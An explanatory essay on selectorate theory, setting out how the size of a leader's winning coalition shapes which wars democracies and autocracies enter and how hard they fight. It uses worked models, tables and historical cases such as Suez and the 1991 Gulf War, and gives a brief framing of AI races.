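# Selectorate theory on how democratic leaders choose contests and how hard they fight, and what it implies for AI races

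## Winning coalitions, selectorates and the puzzle of democratic peace

Selectorate theory explains political leaders' behavior by how many people they must keep satisfied to stay in office. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith applied it to war in a 1999 article and developed it at book length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory predicts that leaders who need many supporters, as democratic leaders usually do, start only wars they expect to win. It also predicts that, once at war, these leaders put more of their country's resources into winning than leaders who need few supporters would.

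The predictions matter for the AI race as well as for war, since governments are competing to be first to build the most capable AI systems. Democracies should hesitate to join such a race if their leaders avoid contests they might lose. But if those leaders try harder than others once they have joined, a democracy already in the race should be difficult to slow down. Both readings draw on the same theory, so choosing between them requires working out how its parts fit together.

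### Who keeps a leader in office

The theory describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, written S, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, written W, is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. Both groups are domestic, so "coalition" here does not mean a set of allied states.

In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate. Elsewhere it can be harder to identify. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of England in 1199, when Richard I died and the choice among three candidates fell to 197 barons and the pope. Those 198 were the whole selectorate. The Soviet Union had a selectorate of nearly all its adult citizens, since almost anyone had at least a tiny chance of rising to political prominence, but its winning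 coalition was small. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, similarly, every adult could vote, but Saddam's hold on power depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

In a democracy, W depends on the electoral rules. Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote, but he needed only enough to pass George Bush's 38 percent. A prime minister can win with less, because in a two-party parliament elected by constituency she needs only about half the votes in half the seats, or about a quarter of all voters. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an online overview of the theory, quotes the theorists' estimate of "about one-quarter or less". The table compares three kinds of regime, using invented but plausible numbers for a country of 40 million adults.

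| Regime | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | W/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 40 million voters | 10 million | 1/4 |
| One-party state with universal suffrage | 40 million citizens | 1,000 officials and officers | 1/40,000 |
| Military junta | 20 senior officers | 10 | 1/2 |

The junta and the one-party state are both autocracies with a small W, but they are at opposite ends of the last column. Some countries with free elections also have a smaller coalition than their voting rules suggest. In many Indian constituencies, a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders need to please the patrons more than the voters. The sizes of the winning coalition and selectorate are even harder to determine in autocracies, and *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, a critique of the theory, questions whether the two concepts are useful where formal rules of succession are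 missing or matter little.

### What a fixed budget can buy

Leaders reward their supporters with private goods and public goods. Private goods, such as money, posts, contracts and permission to be corrupt, go only to members of the winning coalition. Public goods benefit everyone in the country and include the rule of law, national security and victory in a war.

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) use a small example to show how the size of the winning coalition, W, affects whether a leader provides public goods or private rewards. A leader has $1,000 to spend. If she spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets a benefit worth $20. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, each would get only $10 in cash, so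 they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when she needs fifty of them, because $1,000 divided by W is then $20.

Real leaders mix the two, and most policies contain some of each. A new warship defends everyone, but it also enriches the shipbuilder, and more so if the shipbuilder is a crony who never had to bid for the contract. The paper's formal model therefore has the leader choose an amount x of public goods, at a price p per unit, and an amount g of private goods for each supporter, at a total cost of px + Wg. Her best mix satisfies

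V<sub>x</sub> / p = V<sub>g</sub> / W

where V<sub>x</sub> and V<sub>g</sub> are the extra value that a supporter gets from one more unit of each. W stands where a price would stand. One more unit of private goods for every supporter costs ten times as much with a hundred supporters as with ten, while the price of a public good stays the same, so the mix shifts towards public goods as the coalition grows.

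### Why a large selectorate makes a few supporters loyal

So far only W has mattered. S starts to matter when a rival appears and promises to spend the entire $1,000 on whoever helps him to power. A leader who spends less than that on her supporters and keeps the rest ought to lose them.

A sitting leader can keep her supporters because a rival can't promise them a lasting place in his coalition. Once in office, he learns which members of the selectorate are closest to him, by friendship or ideology, and rebuilds his coalition from them. Someone who defected to him has only a W/S chance of a place in it, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. The sitting leader's coalition already consists of the people closest to her, so her supporters can count on their rewards continuing.

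Suppose that all rewards are private. Let R be the whole budget, m the amount that the leader spends in each round, and δ the weight that a supporter gives to the next round compared with the present one. A loyal supporter receives m/W in every round. A defector receives R/W once, and after that has a W/S chance of receiving m/W in every round. The leader keeps her coalition if

m ≥ R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

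If δ is 0.8, the leader who draws her ten supporters from a selectorate of twenty, as in the junta, must spend about $333 of her $1,000 to hold them. If she draws them from ten thousand people, she needs only about $200, because a new ruler could more easily do without them. These figures extend the original example and do not appear in it. More patient supporters cost even less, because they give more weight to the future rewards that a defector would probably lose.

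A leader with a hundred supporters relies on public goods instead. People enjoy these whether or not they are in the coalition, so a supporter loses nothing by defecting. The leader must therefore match the rival's offer in full and spend the whole $1,000, however large the selectorate is.

A leader thus has much more money to spare with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate than with a large coalition, which leaves her little or none. In the model itself the sitting leader always survives, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledge that they go beyond it when they connect this surplus to time in office. They conjecture that unspent money works as a reserve, which an autocrat in a crisis can use to pay supporters to put up with bad news. A democratic leader has already spent nearly everything, so she is more vulnerable to bad news, especially a lost war.

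### The democratic peace and its companions

The 1999 article applied this theory to the democratic peace, which international relations scholars had argued over for decades. The democratic peace is the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. CDDRL's *The influence of democracy on international peace* (2026), a brief from a Stanford research centre, reports that most studies find the relationship robust, including recent work with updated data and newer statistical methods.

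The absence of wars between democracies is weaker evidence for the democratic peace than the raw counts suggest, because wars are rare between any two states. Ray (2019), in *A Lakatosian View of the Democratic Peace Research Program*, a review that began as a 1999 conference paper, describes a study by Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett that took every pair of states in every year from 1946 to 1986. Of these 264,819 observations, 17,876 concerned two democracies, and none of those produced a war. But Ray estimates that democracies would have fought only about nine wars against each other between 1816 and 1992 had they fought at the same rate as other states. If historians reclassified a handful of disputed cases, the difference could disappear. Much of the confidence in the finding therefore comes from militarized disputes, which are threats, displays and uses of force that mostly fall short of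 war. These are far more common than wars, and democracies also have fewer of them with each other.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, set out to explain eight regularities together, the absence of war between democracies and seven others that researchers had found alongside it:

1. Democracies rarely, if ever, fight wars against each other.
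2. They do fight wars against states that are not democracies.
3. They win a disproportionate share of the wars they fight.
4. When two democracies get into a dispute, they tend to settle it peacefully.
5. Democracies are more likely to start wars against autocracies than autocracies are to start wars against democracies.
6. In the wars that they start, democracies lose fewer lives, and the fighting is shorter.
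7. States in transition to democracy do seem to fight one another.
8. Large democracies appear more constrained to avoid war than small ones.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Ray cites one reanalysis that casts doubt on the claim about states in transition, and several others suggesting that a democratizing state sees more conflict only if most of its neighbours are undemocratic. The evidence that democracies tend to win their wars is firmer, but the reason is unsettled. Democracies may pick weaker targets, mobilize more resources, field soldiers who fight with more conviction for a government they regard as legitimate, or get help from other democracies. The first two explanations matter most to selectorate theory, and they are hard to tell apart because a state that chooses easy fights and a state that fights hard will both win often.

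### Why norms and constraints seemed insufficient

Two explanations of the democratic peace already existed. The first holds that people in democracies learn to settle disputes at home by compromise and do the same with other democracies. They abandon compromise with autocracies, which they cannot trust to reciprocate, in order to protect themselves. This would explain why democracies fight other states but not each other. The four theorists considered the explanation ad hoc because it inferred the norm from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. They also thought it conflicted with some facts, which the course notes *Selectorate theory* summarize. Democracies conquered colonies whose inhabitants posed no threat to them, so self-protection cannot have been the reason. They have also acted covertly against other democracies, as the United States did against elected governments in Iran,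 Guatemala and Chile, among others, during the Cold War.

Defenders of the democratic peace reply, as *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* sets out, that the targets of the covert operations were not stable, long-standing democracies and that covert action does not count as war between states by the usual criteria. This preserves the claim that democracies do not go to war with each other. It does less to support the explanation based on norms, because a president who felt bound to respect elected governments would be unlikely to overthrow one covertly.

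The second explanation is that democratic leaders are constrained. They need the consent of a legislature and a public, and the people who would pay for a war and die in it can refuse. But this constraint should apply whoever the opponent is, so it should also hold leaders back from wars with autocracies, and democracies fight plenty of those. In the theorists' view, earlier writers had mostly asserted that democratic leaders were more constrained without deriving the constraint from anything. Reluctance to fight also does not explain why democracies win so often when they do fight.

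Selectorate theory starts from the assumption that leaders, whatever else they want, want to keep their jobs. Ray considers this more basic than the traditional assumption that states seek power or security, because a leader whose country is invaded or defeated is unlikely to stay in office and so has a selfish reason to care about both. The theory also doesn't depend on democratic leaders being nicer people than autocrats. It holds that leaders with the same ambition will behave differently when the size of their winning coalition (W) differs.

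Explaining all eight regularities would be an achievement, but it would be a weak test of selectorate theory, because the regularities were already known and the theory was built with them in mind. Stronger evidence has to come from predictions that nobody had checked beforehand, or from cases where the theory and its rivals predict different outcomes.

### Reasoning backwards from defeat

In selectorate theory, a leader deciding whether to fight reasons backward from the war's outcome. She first asks how defeat would affect her hold on office. She then works out how much effort each side would make, meaning the resources each leader would move from other uses into winning. Each leader's effort depends on the size of their coalition, which is why the theory expects two democracies to be especially wary of each other. Finally, she decides whether to enter by comparing her chance of victory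 with her entry threshold, the lowest chance of winning at which she would accept the contest.

Working in this order shows that the two predictions are linked. A leader who would lose office if defeated will set a high threshold for going to war. But if she also expects to fight harder than her opponent, her chance of winning rises, and some wars that looked too risky from a comparison of armies alone will meet the threshold.

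## Does losing a war cost a democratic leader more?

Selectorate theory's two predictions about war both depend on the premise that defeat is more likely to remove a leader from office if she needs many supporters. The earlier budget example shows why this might be. Suppose a defeat takes away a public good worth $20 to everyone, and supporters judge their leader by what they receive while she is in office. A leader with ten supporters can make up their loss with $200 in private goods. If she drew those ten from a selectorate (S) of twenty, she had about $667 of her $1,000 to spare. A leader with a hundred supporters would need $2,000, which is twice her budget.

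### Three ways to measure the cost of defeat

The example concerns the chance of losing office after a defeat. A leader should also care how much winning would have lowered that chance, and what will happen to her after she loses office. The table shows these quantities separately, using invented numbers for a democratic leader and a dictator.

| | Democratic leader | Dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing office if she stays at peace | 40% | 15% |
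| Chance of losing office after victory | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of losing office after defeat | 60% | 45% |
| Difference between defeat and victory | 20 points | 40 points |
| Cost of losing office | 1 (retirement) | 3 (exile or prison) |
| Difference × cost | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Here the dictator's personal stake in winning is six times the democratic leader's, because the war's outcome changes his chances of keeping office twice as much and he has more to fear from losing it. Defeated democratic leaders still lose office more often than defeated dictators, but democratic leaders often lose office whatever the war's outcome. A historian who counted only losers would therefore wrongly conclude that defeat hurts democratic leaders more.

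The dictator also has more to lose in the theory's mathematics. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader who stays in office receives Ψ + R − m, where Ψ is the value of holding office for its own sake and R − m is the unspent part of the budget. A leader who is removed receives zero. If Ψ is worth $200, a democrat who spends her whole budget loses $200 when she is removed, while the dictator, who keeps $667, loses $867. The democrat would therefore have more at stake in a war only if defeat raised her risk of removal more than four times as much as it raised the dictator's. The model also assigns zero to every outcome after office, so it does not distinguish a leader who retires safely from one who is executed.

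### How often losing leaders fall

Before selectorate theory took its full form, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) argued in *War and the Fate of Regimes* that international wars can lead to violent regime change from within the countries involved. But violent regime change is a poor measure for comparing democrats with dictators, because a prime minister can resign after a lost war without the regime changing.

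Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson (1995), in *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, looked instead at how long individual leaders lasted after their countries entered a war. Their data covered wars from 1816 to 1975. They used a Weibull regression, which estimates a hazard, meaning the rate at which leaders still in office lose it. The basic form is

h(t) = λαt<sup>α−1</sup>

where t is the time since the war began and λ depends on the leader's circumstances, including whether she lost. If α is below 1, the danger fades with time, and if it is above 1, the danger grows. The method can also handle leaders who were still in office when the record stopped.

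Defeat and high costs put leaders of all types in greater political danger. This supports the general idea that leaders are held responsible for their wars, but not the premise that defeat endangers democrats more. The same study comes closer to that premise with its finding that long experience in office protected authoritarian leaders from the political danger of war much more than it protected democrats. This fits the idea that a dictator's supporters grow loyal over time, but it also implies that a new dictator has little protection.

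In *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003), Sebastian Rosato compared what happened to democratic and autocratic leaders who lost wars or fought costly ones. Democrats who lost were at most slightly more likely than autocrats to be out of office afterwards, while autocrats who lost were considerably more likely to end up in exile, in prison or dead. Rosato multiplied the chance of removal by its consequences, as in the last row of the table, and concluded that democratic leaders did not face higher expected costs from a failed war.

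Any such comparison rests on very few democratic defeats. If a sample contains ten of them, one resignation changes the removal rate by ten percentage points. The theory predicts this shortage, and Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson found that democratic leaders chose wars with a lower risk of defeat.

This creates a more serious problem than small numbers. If democratic leaders rarely choose losing wars, many of the wars they lose will be ones that others forced on them. Voters may forgive a prime minister for losing to a stronger neighbour that invaded. Her survival in office is then weak evidence of what would happen to a prime minister who started a war and lost it, which is the case a leader considers when deciding whether to attack.

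### Who gets the blame

There is evidence that blame matters in this way. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, separated leaders who were culpable for a war from those who were not. She counted a leader as culpable if he was in power when the war began, or if he took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Dwight Eisenhower, for example, became president during the Korean War but was not from Harry Truman's party, so he would not count as culpable. Slides that Croco prepared for the National Academies describe an original dataset of 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders.

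Croco found that domestic audiences were willing to punish losing leaders who were culpable, meaning responsible for the war, and to spare losing leaders who were not. Culpable leaders were also more likely to get a favourable outcome. Her results help the selectorate theorists answer Rosato, because a comparison that mixes culpable and blameless losers will understate the danger to a democratic leader who chooses war. They also suggest that personal responsibility could make a leader fight harder whatever the size of her winning coalition (W).

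Earlier studies disagreed about whether war outcomes mattered more to democratic leaders or to autocrats. In *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016), Croco and Jessica Weeks argued that those studies had left out whether people held the leader responsible for the war and whether the country's institutions made it possible to remove him. Some autocrats face a party or a group of officers who can dismiss them, while others do not. On this view, averaging over all autocrats hides a difference that may be as important as the one between autocracy and democracy.

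### How much the outcome matters

Once a leader is at war, her incentive to fight hard depends on how much better victory would be for her than defeat. Giacomo Chiozza and H. E. Goemans studied this difference in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), using records of leaders from 1919 onward. They found that the outcome of a war made little difference to how long democratic leaders stayed in office, whereas defeat substantially shortened other leaders' tenure.

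One reason may be that victory does little for democratic leaders. George Bush lost re-election in November 1992, less than two years after winning the Gulf War. *International conflict and the fate of leaders* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2011) cites a column from March 1991, just after the war, in which Anna Quindlen of the New York Times was confident that he would win, and many people would have agreed with her.

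The selectorate model can account for this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues solve it for strategies that depend only on the current state of the game, not its history. A supporter choosing between a leader and a rival compares what each will provide from now on, so neither last year's victory nor last year's defeat matters in itself. The theory can therefore explain why democratic leaders fall after lost wars only if supporters judge the leader while the war still counts as part of her current performance, or treat defeat as a sign of how well she will govern in future.

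In their 2011 work, Chiozza and Goemans also distinguished leaders who leave office by the regular route, such as an election or the end of a term, from those forced out by a coup or revolt. They argued that a leader who expects to leave by the regular route has little to gain from an international conflict, while one who fears a coup may have a good deal to gain, because victory can strengthen his hold on power. The distinction matters because the way a leader loses office affects what happens to him afterward. A leader who loses an election usually returns to private life, but officers who overthrow a dictator have reason to make sure he can't return to power.

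Goemans's earlier study of the First World War, *War and Punishment* (2000), focused on what happens to leaders after they lose office. German and Russian leaders kept fighting after realising they were losing. Goemans found that the fate they expected after losing office could explain this decision, but their overall chance of losing office could not. In a case like this, fear of punishment prolongs a war that a leader with a safe retirement might have ended.

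### How the opposite premise can also produce peace

Alexandre Debs and Goemans built a theory of war on this evidence in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). Contrary to the selectorate premise, they hold that a dictator's survival in office depends more on the outcome of war than a democrat's does, and that a dictator suffers more if he loses office. Yet they too predict that democracies will rarely fight each other.

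Their argument is about the concessions leaders make to avoid war. Because war destroys lives and money, two governments can usually find some division of what they are disputing that both would prefer to fighting. But a leader faces domestic consequences for whatever she concedes. If a concession would barely affect her hold on office, and losing office would mean retirement, she is freer to compromise than a dictator who might face a coup for the same concession.

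A simplified version, which is not the notation of their article, shows how this works. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, and the leader who holds it has a probability p of winning a war. If she lost the whole territory, her chance of losing office would rise by s, and losing office would cost her c. Losing part of it raises the risk in proportion. War also costs her k, whoever wins. Giving up a share x therefore costs her x(1 + sc), while fighting has an expected cost of (1 − p)(1 + sc) + k. She prefers the concession as long as

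x ≤ (1 − p) + k / (1 + sc).

The term (1 − p) is the share she would expect to lose by fighting. The last term is the extra share she will give up to avoid war, and it shrinks as sc grows. Her opponent makes a similar calculation and will accept somewhat less than he could expect to win by force. Together, these two amounts make up the range of settlements that both leaders prefer to war.

With the table's values of sc (0.2 for a democrat and 1.2 for a dictator) and a war cost of 0.2 for each, a democrat will give up an extra 17 percent of the territory and a dictator an extra 9 percent. The range is about 33 percent of the territory between two democrats, 26 percent between a democrat and a dictator, and 18 percent between two dictators. If both leaders are overconfident, so that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 130 percent, each range shrinks by 30 points. Two democrats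 can then still reach a settlement, but neither of the other pairs can.

The democrat in this model keeps the peace because compromise does her little harm. In selectorate theory, she is wary of fighting another democracy because defeat would harm her a lot and she expects the other side to fight hard. Both theories predict peace between democracies, so that peace doesn't show which premise is right. Debs and Goemans report separate evidence that their theory successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get involved in wars. For democracies, we have to choose between the theories using records of what happened to leaders, which leave a good deal of uncertainty because they include few democratic defeats.

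### Eden after Suez, Hussein after Kuwait

Two defeats seem to fit the selectorate premise. In autumn 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal Company. The military operation went fairly well, but the United States refused to support the pound, and Britain accepted a ceasefire within days of landing troops. Eden resigned in January 1957. Saddam Hussein suffered a far worse defeat in 1991, when American-led forces drove his army out of Kuwait. Revolts then broke out across much of Iraq, but the Republican Guard put them down, and Saddam ruled for another twelve years.

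Defeat exposed Saddam to a much worse fate than Eden's. Eden's Conservative Party stayed in government and won the next election, and Eden became an earl, published his memoirs and lived until 1977. Saddam stayed in power long after his defeat in Kuwait in 1991, but that defeat still put his life at risk, because the rebels would probably have killed him had they won. When an American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003, he went into hiding, and Iraq hanged him in 2006.

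The two cases also cannot establish how often leaders like these fall. Eden was seriously ill and gave his health as the reason for resigning, so the effect of the defeat is hard to isolate even in his case. A different pair of cases would point the other way. Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, took his country into the Suez war alongside Eden and stayed in office until the following May, when his government fell over taxes. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military junta, lost power within days of the surrender in the Falklands in 1982 and later went to prison.

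### The version that survives

The evidence suggests that a democratic leader who chooses a war and loses it puts her job at real risk, and that she has few private rewards with which to win back disappointed supporters. It does not show that defeat hurts her more than it would hurt a dictator. The outcome of a war seems to matter at least as much to a dictator's survival in office, and he is much more likely to suffer if he loses office.

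The modest version may be enough to make democrats cautious. If a leader cares only about keeping her job, she should enter a war when her chance of winning is at least

(L − P) / (L − V),

where L, P and V are her chances of losing office after defeat, at peace and after victory. In the table, this entry threshold is 75 percent for the dictator and 100 percent for the democrat. The outcome matters less to her than to him, but victory does nothing for her, so any risk of defeat is a reason to stay out. A democrat who also valued the victory itself would accept somewhat worse odds.

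The prediction about war effort is harder to defend this way, because once the fighting starts, the dictator has more to gain personally from winning. If large-coalition leaders still put more into their wars, the reason must be what else each leader could do with the money.

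## How the size of the winning coalition sets war effort

A leader who spends a million dollars on a war can't also hand it to her supporters. This costs each supporter $100,000 if she has ten of them, but only ten cents if she has ten million. Selectorate theory's prediction about war effort rests on this difference. In its simplest form, the prediction doesn't depend on whether defeat is worse for a democrat or for a dictator.

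### When extra effort pays

Suppose that a country is already at war and its leader has spare resources R. She can put all of R into the war and win, or she can hold it back, lose, and divide it among the W members of her winning coalition. Victory is worth v to every citizen. The war also costs each of them k, whoever wins. A supporter therefore receives v − k if the leader fights hard and R/W − k if she doesn't. The cost k is the same either way and drops out, so her supporters prefer the extra effort when

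v > R/W.

If R is 1,000,000 and v is 10, the switch comes at a coalition of 100,000. The table applies these numbers to the three regimes introduced at the start and to a coalition of exactly 100,000.

| Regime | Winning coalition (W) | Each supporter's share of R | Value of victory to each supporter | Better use of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military junta | 10 | 100,000 | 10 | Private goods |
| One-party state | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Private goods |
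| At the switch | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Parliamentary democracy | 10 million | 0.10 | 10 | War effort |

Multiplying both sides by W gives Wv > R. The leader compares the cost of winning with what victory is worth to her whole coalition, and ignores everyone outside it. In the country of 40 million adults, victory would be worth 400 million in total and would cost 1 million. The one-party ruler's thousand supporters would gain only 10,000 between them, so he doesn't pay to win. The democratic leader also ignores most of the country, but her ten million supporters would gain 100 million, so she pays.

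Few leaders can buy a certain victory. If spending R raises the chance of winning by only 20 percentage points, the expected benefit is 2 rather than 10, and the leader switches to spending R on the war only when the coalition reaches 500,000. Extra effort helps least when the outcome is nearly settled. A great power fighting a tiny neighbour has little reason to spend more, however many supporters its leader needs.

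This condition does not include the size of the selectorate (S) or what happens to the leader after defeat. The leader does what her supporters would prefer. Evidence on leaders' survival suggests that a dictator often has more to lose personally from defeat than a democratic leader does, but in the simple version of the model he still limits his war effort because his supporters would rather have the money.

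The selectorate theorists have used the same reasoning to compare two pieces of military advice. Sun Tzu, who wrote for a monarch some 2,500 years ago, praised the commander who never needs to raise a second levy of troops. Caspar Weinberger, the US secretary of defense, argued in 1984 that the United States should commit troops to combat only wholeheartedly and with the clear aim of winning. According to the theory, each man's advice suited the kind of leader he served. The comparison illustrates the theory well but is a weak test of it, because ancient armies were hard to feed, which would also explain Sun Tzu's advice.

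### When effort changes the cost of the war

The cost k dropped out because the leader's choice did not affect it. Sometimes it does. A government that gives up at once may spare its people most of the destruction, so that only those who fight on pay k. Extra effort then pays only when

v > R/W + k.

In other wars, a strong effort persuades the enemy to stop early, and it is the half-hearted side that suffers a long war. If only the side that makes no extra effort pays k, the condition becomes

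v > R/W − k.

With k at 4 and the other numbers unchanged, the coalition size at which effort becomes worthwhile rises to about 167,000 when surrender does little harm, and falls to about 71,000 when effort shortens the war. In both cases, a larger coalition still makes effort more likely to be worthwhile.

However large the coalition, fighting hard isn't worthwhile if surrender avoids a cost at least as large as the value of victory. The theory therefore implies that a democratic leader whose country faces ruin over a minor issue should give in, and that her voters should want her to.

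### The 1999 game, move by move

In their 1999 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues made the choice of effort one stage of a longer game:

1. **Enter or negotiate.** Leaders in a dispute choose between war and a negotiated settlement.
2. **Choose effort.** If there is a war, each leader decides how much of her available resources to move into it. She keeps the rest to reward her supporters.
3. **Fight.** Chance plays a part in who wins, but a side that makes more effort is more likely to win.
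4. **Face reselection.** Supporters consider what they received from the war or settlement, together with their share of whatever the leader kept back. They then decide whether to keep her or replace her with a rival.

How much a leader spends on a war depends on what will persuade his supporters to keep him afterwards. If the one-party ruler holds back his million and loses, he can still give each of his thousand supporters 1,000, which a rival may struggle to match. If he spends the million and wins, each supporter gets a victory worth 10 and no money, so winning that way could weaken his position.

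A democratic leader can't make up for a defeat by giving her supporters private rewards, so her political survival depends on whether her policy succeeds. The article argues that this is why democratic leaders shift more resources into a war than autocrats do. The extra effort gives them a military advantage, and potential attackers who expect it have a reason to choose another target.

Leaders in the game can spend some of their resources on the war and the rest on their supporters. If one more dollar of effort raises the chance of victory by a small amount d, it is worth spending when d × v is greater than 1/W, the amount each supporter would otherwise receive. Usually d falls as spending rises, because the most useful weapons and troops come first. A leader with few supporters soon reaches the point where another dollar is better spent on them. With more supporters, 1/W is smaller, so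 she spends more on the war before reaching that point.

### Dividing one budget three ways

A leader at war still has to pay for public goods such as schools and police. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025), a working paper by one of the original four theorists and a doctoral student, includes this spending in its model. A leader in a dispute divides her budget R among public goods, private goods and effort, which covers diplomacy as well as fighting.

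Let x be the amount of public goods, at a price p per unit, g the private goods that each supporter receives, and e the war effort. The part of a supporter's expected benefit that the leader controls is then

√x + ρ√g + √e.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The term ρ (rho) is the chance that the supporter will still be in the coalition when the leader hands out the private goods. A supporter who might be dropped before then values the promised goods less.

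The leader has to keep px + Wg + e within R. Her best plan is to move money around until the last dollar buys the same amount of support in each use. If it bought more support as effort than as private goods, for example, she could gain by moving it. At that point she spends e/p on public goods and ρ²e/W on private goods. Adding these to e and setting the total equal to R gives effort as a share of the budget:

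e/R = 1 / (1 + 1/p + ρ²/W).

In the denominator, 1 represents the war, 1/p represents public goods, and ρ²/W represents private goods. All three draw on the same resources. As the coalition grows, the private goods term shrinks, which leaves more for the war and for public goods.

This formula also leaves out how much the leader values keeping her job. In the model, she divides the budget in the way that gives her the best chance of survival, and that division would be the same if office were worth twice as much to her. A dictator who fears losing office has no reason to move money from his supporters to the army if his supporters keep him in power.

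### Why long-serving autocrats make less effort

The chance ρ rises with a leader's time in office because she gradually learns whom she can trust. In the original theory, a new leader learned this as soon as she took power and rebuilt her coalition at once. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) replaced that single purge with a gradual one. In each round, the leader may discover that she dislikes or distrusts a particular supporter, and if she does, she replaces them. A supporter who is replaced may be imprisoned or killed, or may just lose a profitable contract. Over time, more of the remaining supporters are people she trusts, so they can be more confident of staying.

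In the 2025 model, the share of people whom a leader trusts is W/S. Valenzuela Correa and Smith reason that a leader who needs only a few supporters can be very selective about her friends, whereas one who needs many will exclude only the people she really dislikes. If q is the chance of detecting an untrusted supporter in a round, then after t rounds the share of trusted people in the coalition is

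a = (W/S) / [W/S + (1 − W/S)(1 − q)<sup>t</sup>],

and a supporter's chance of staying is ρ = 1 − q(1 − a).

If the coalition is 5 percent of the selectorate and the detection rate is 0.3, the leader at first distrusts 95 percent of her coalition. In the first round she finds out 30 percent of those supporters and replaces them. That is 28.5 percent of the coalition, so each supporter has a 71.5 percent chance of staying. If the coalition is half the selectorate, she at first distrusts only half of her supporters, so each one's chance of staying is already 85 percent in the first round.

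The next table follows both leaders over time, with the price of public goods and the size of the selectorate both set to 1.

| Rounds in office | Chance of staying, W = 0.05 | War effort, W = 0.05 | Chance of staying, W = 0.5 | War effort, W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 8.2% of budget | 85% | 29.0% of budget |
| 5 | 77% | 7.2% | 96% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 5.5% | 99% | 25.2% |
| Very many | 100% | 4.5% | 100% | 25.0% |

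A new leader with the large coalition makes about three and a half times the effort of a new leader with the small one. The ratio is five and a half when both leaders are entrenched. Time in office cuts the small-coalition leader's effort almost in half, because private goods, which already take up most of the budget, become even more effective at winning support. It affects the large-coalition leader's effort much less. A new small-coalition leader still makes far less effort than an entrenched large-coalition leader, so coalition size matters more than tenure.

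These numbers illustrate the direction of each effect and can't be used to forecast any government's military budget. Even if the coalition included the entire selectorate, the leader in this example would spend only a third of her budget on a war, because its three uses would then have the same price and the same returns.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith test what their model implies about who starts disputes, but not its prediction about effort. Melnick and colleagues provide some evidence for the learning process itself. They found that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, while private goods make up a larger share of what they do provide. These changes were smaller than the differences associated with coalition size, as they are in the table. But a fall in public goods at home doesn't show that a long-serving autocrat will commit fewer resources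 to a war.

A larger coalition lowers the claim of private goods through W but raises it through ρ, because a leader who trusts more people replaces fewer of them. The first effect is larger when learning is slow, as in the table, but the second can be larger when learning is fast. With a detection rate of 0.8, a new leader puts 38 percent of her budget into a war if her coalition is a quarter of the selectorate, and 37 percent if it is half. Valenzuela Correa and Smith state that effort rises with coalition size without noting this exception, which is small and fades as leaders become established.

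A large selectorate also makes a new leader choosier here, whereas in the original theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it makes supporters more loyal. Her choosiness lowers her supporters' chance of staying and makes private goods less useful to her, so she puts slightly more into the war. With a coalition of 0.05, doubling the selectorate from 0.5 to 1 raises a new leader's effort from 7.9 to 8.2 percent of the budget. The effect of coalition size (W) is much more consistent across versions of the theory than the effect of selectorate size (S).

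### Who benefits from victory

All of these calculations treat victory as a public good. That is reasonable for a war that removes a threat to the whole country, but less so for a war over an oil field, since the leader can give the revenue to whomever she likes.

Suppose that victory also adds an amount L to the leader's budget, and that she shares it among her supporters. Extra effort then pays when v + L/W is greater than R/W, which moves the switch to a coalition of

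W = (R − L) / v.

With the earlier numbers and L at 900,000, the switching point falls from 100,000 supporters to 10,000. If L is more than R, the war pays for itself, and even a junta of ten will fight as hard as it can. Its members each gain more than a democratic leader's supporters do, because fewer people share the profit.

Autocrats seem to prefer wars of this kind. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2006) argued in *Selection institutions and war aims* that leaders with small coalitions are more likely to seek territory to increase the state's resources. This qualifies the prediction about effort, because the wars autocrats choose may be those in which they have most reason to try hard. Bausch (2015) built a computer simulation in *Democracy, war effort, and the systemic democratic peace* in which leaders distribute their winnings to domestic groups after a dispute and then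 stand for reselection. Such winnings are closer to private goods than to national security.

Democracies may have a different reason to keep fighting. When a war is about policy, such as a neighbour's support for rebels, the loser can promise to change and then break the promise once the winning army has gone home. Morrow and colleagues argued that states with large coalitions are more willing to solve this problem by continuing the war until they have removed the enemy leader. A large-coalition leader might therefore spend more on a war partly because she wants a different kind of victory that takes longer to achieve.

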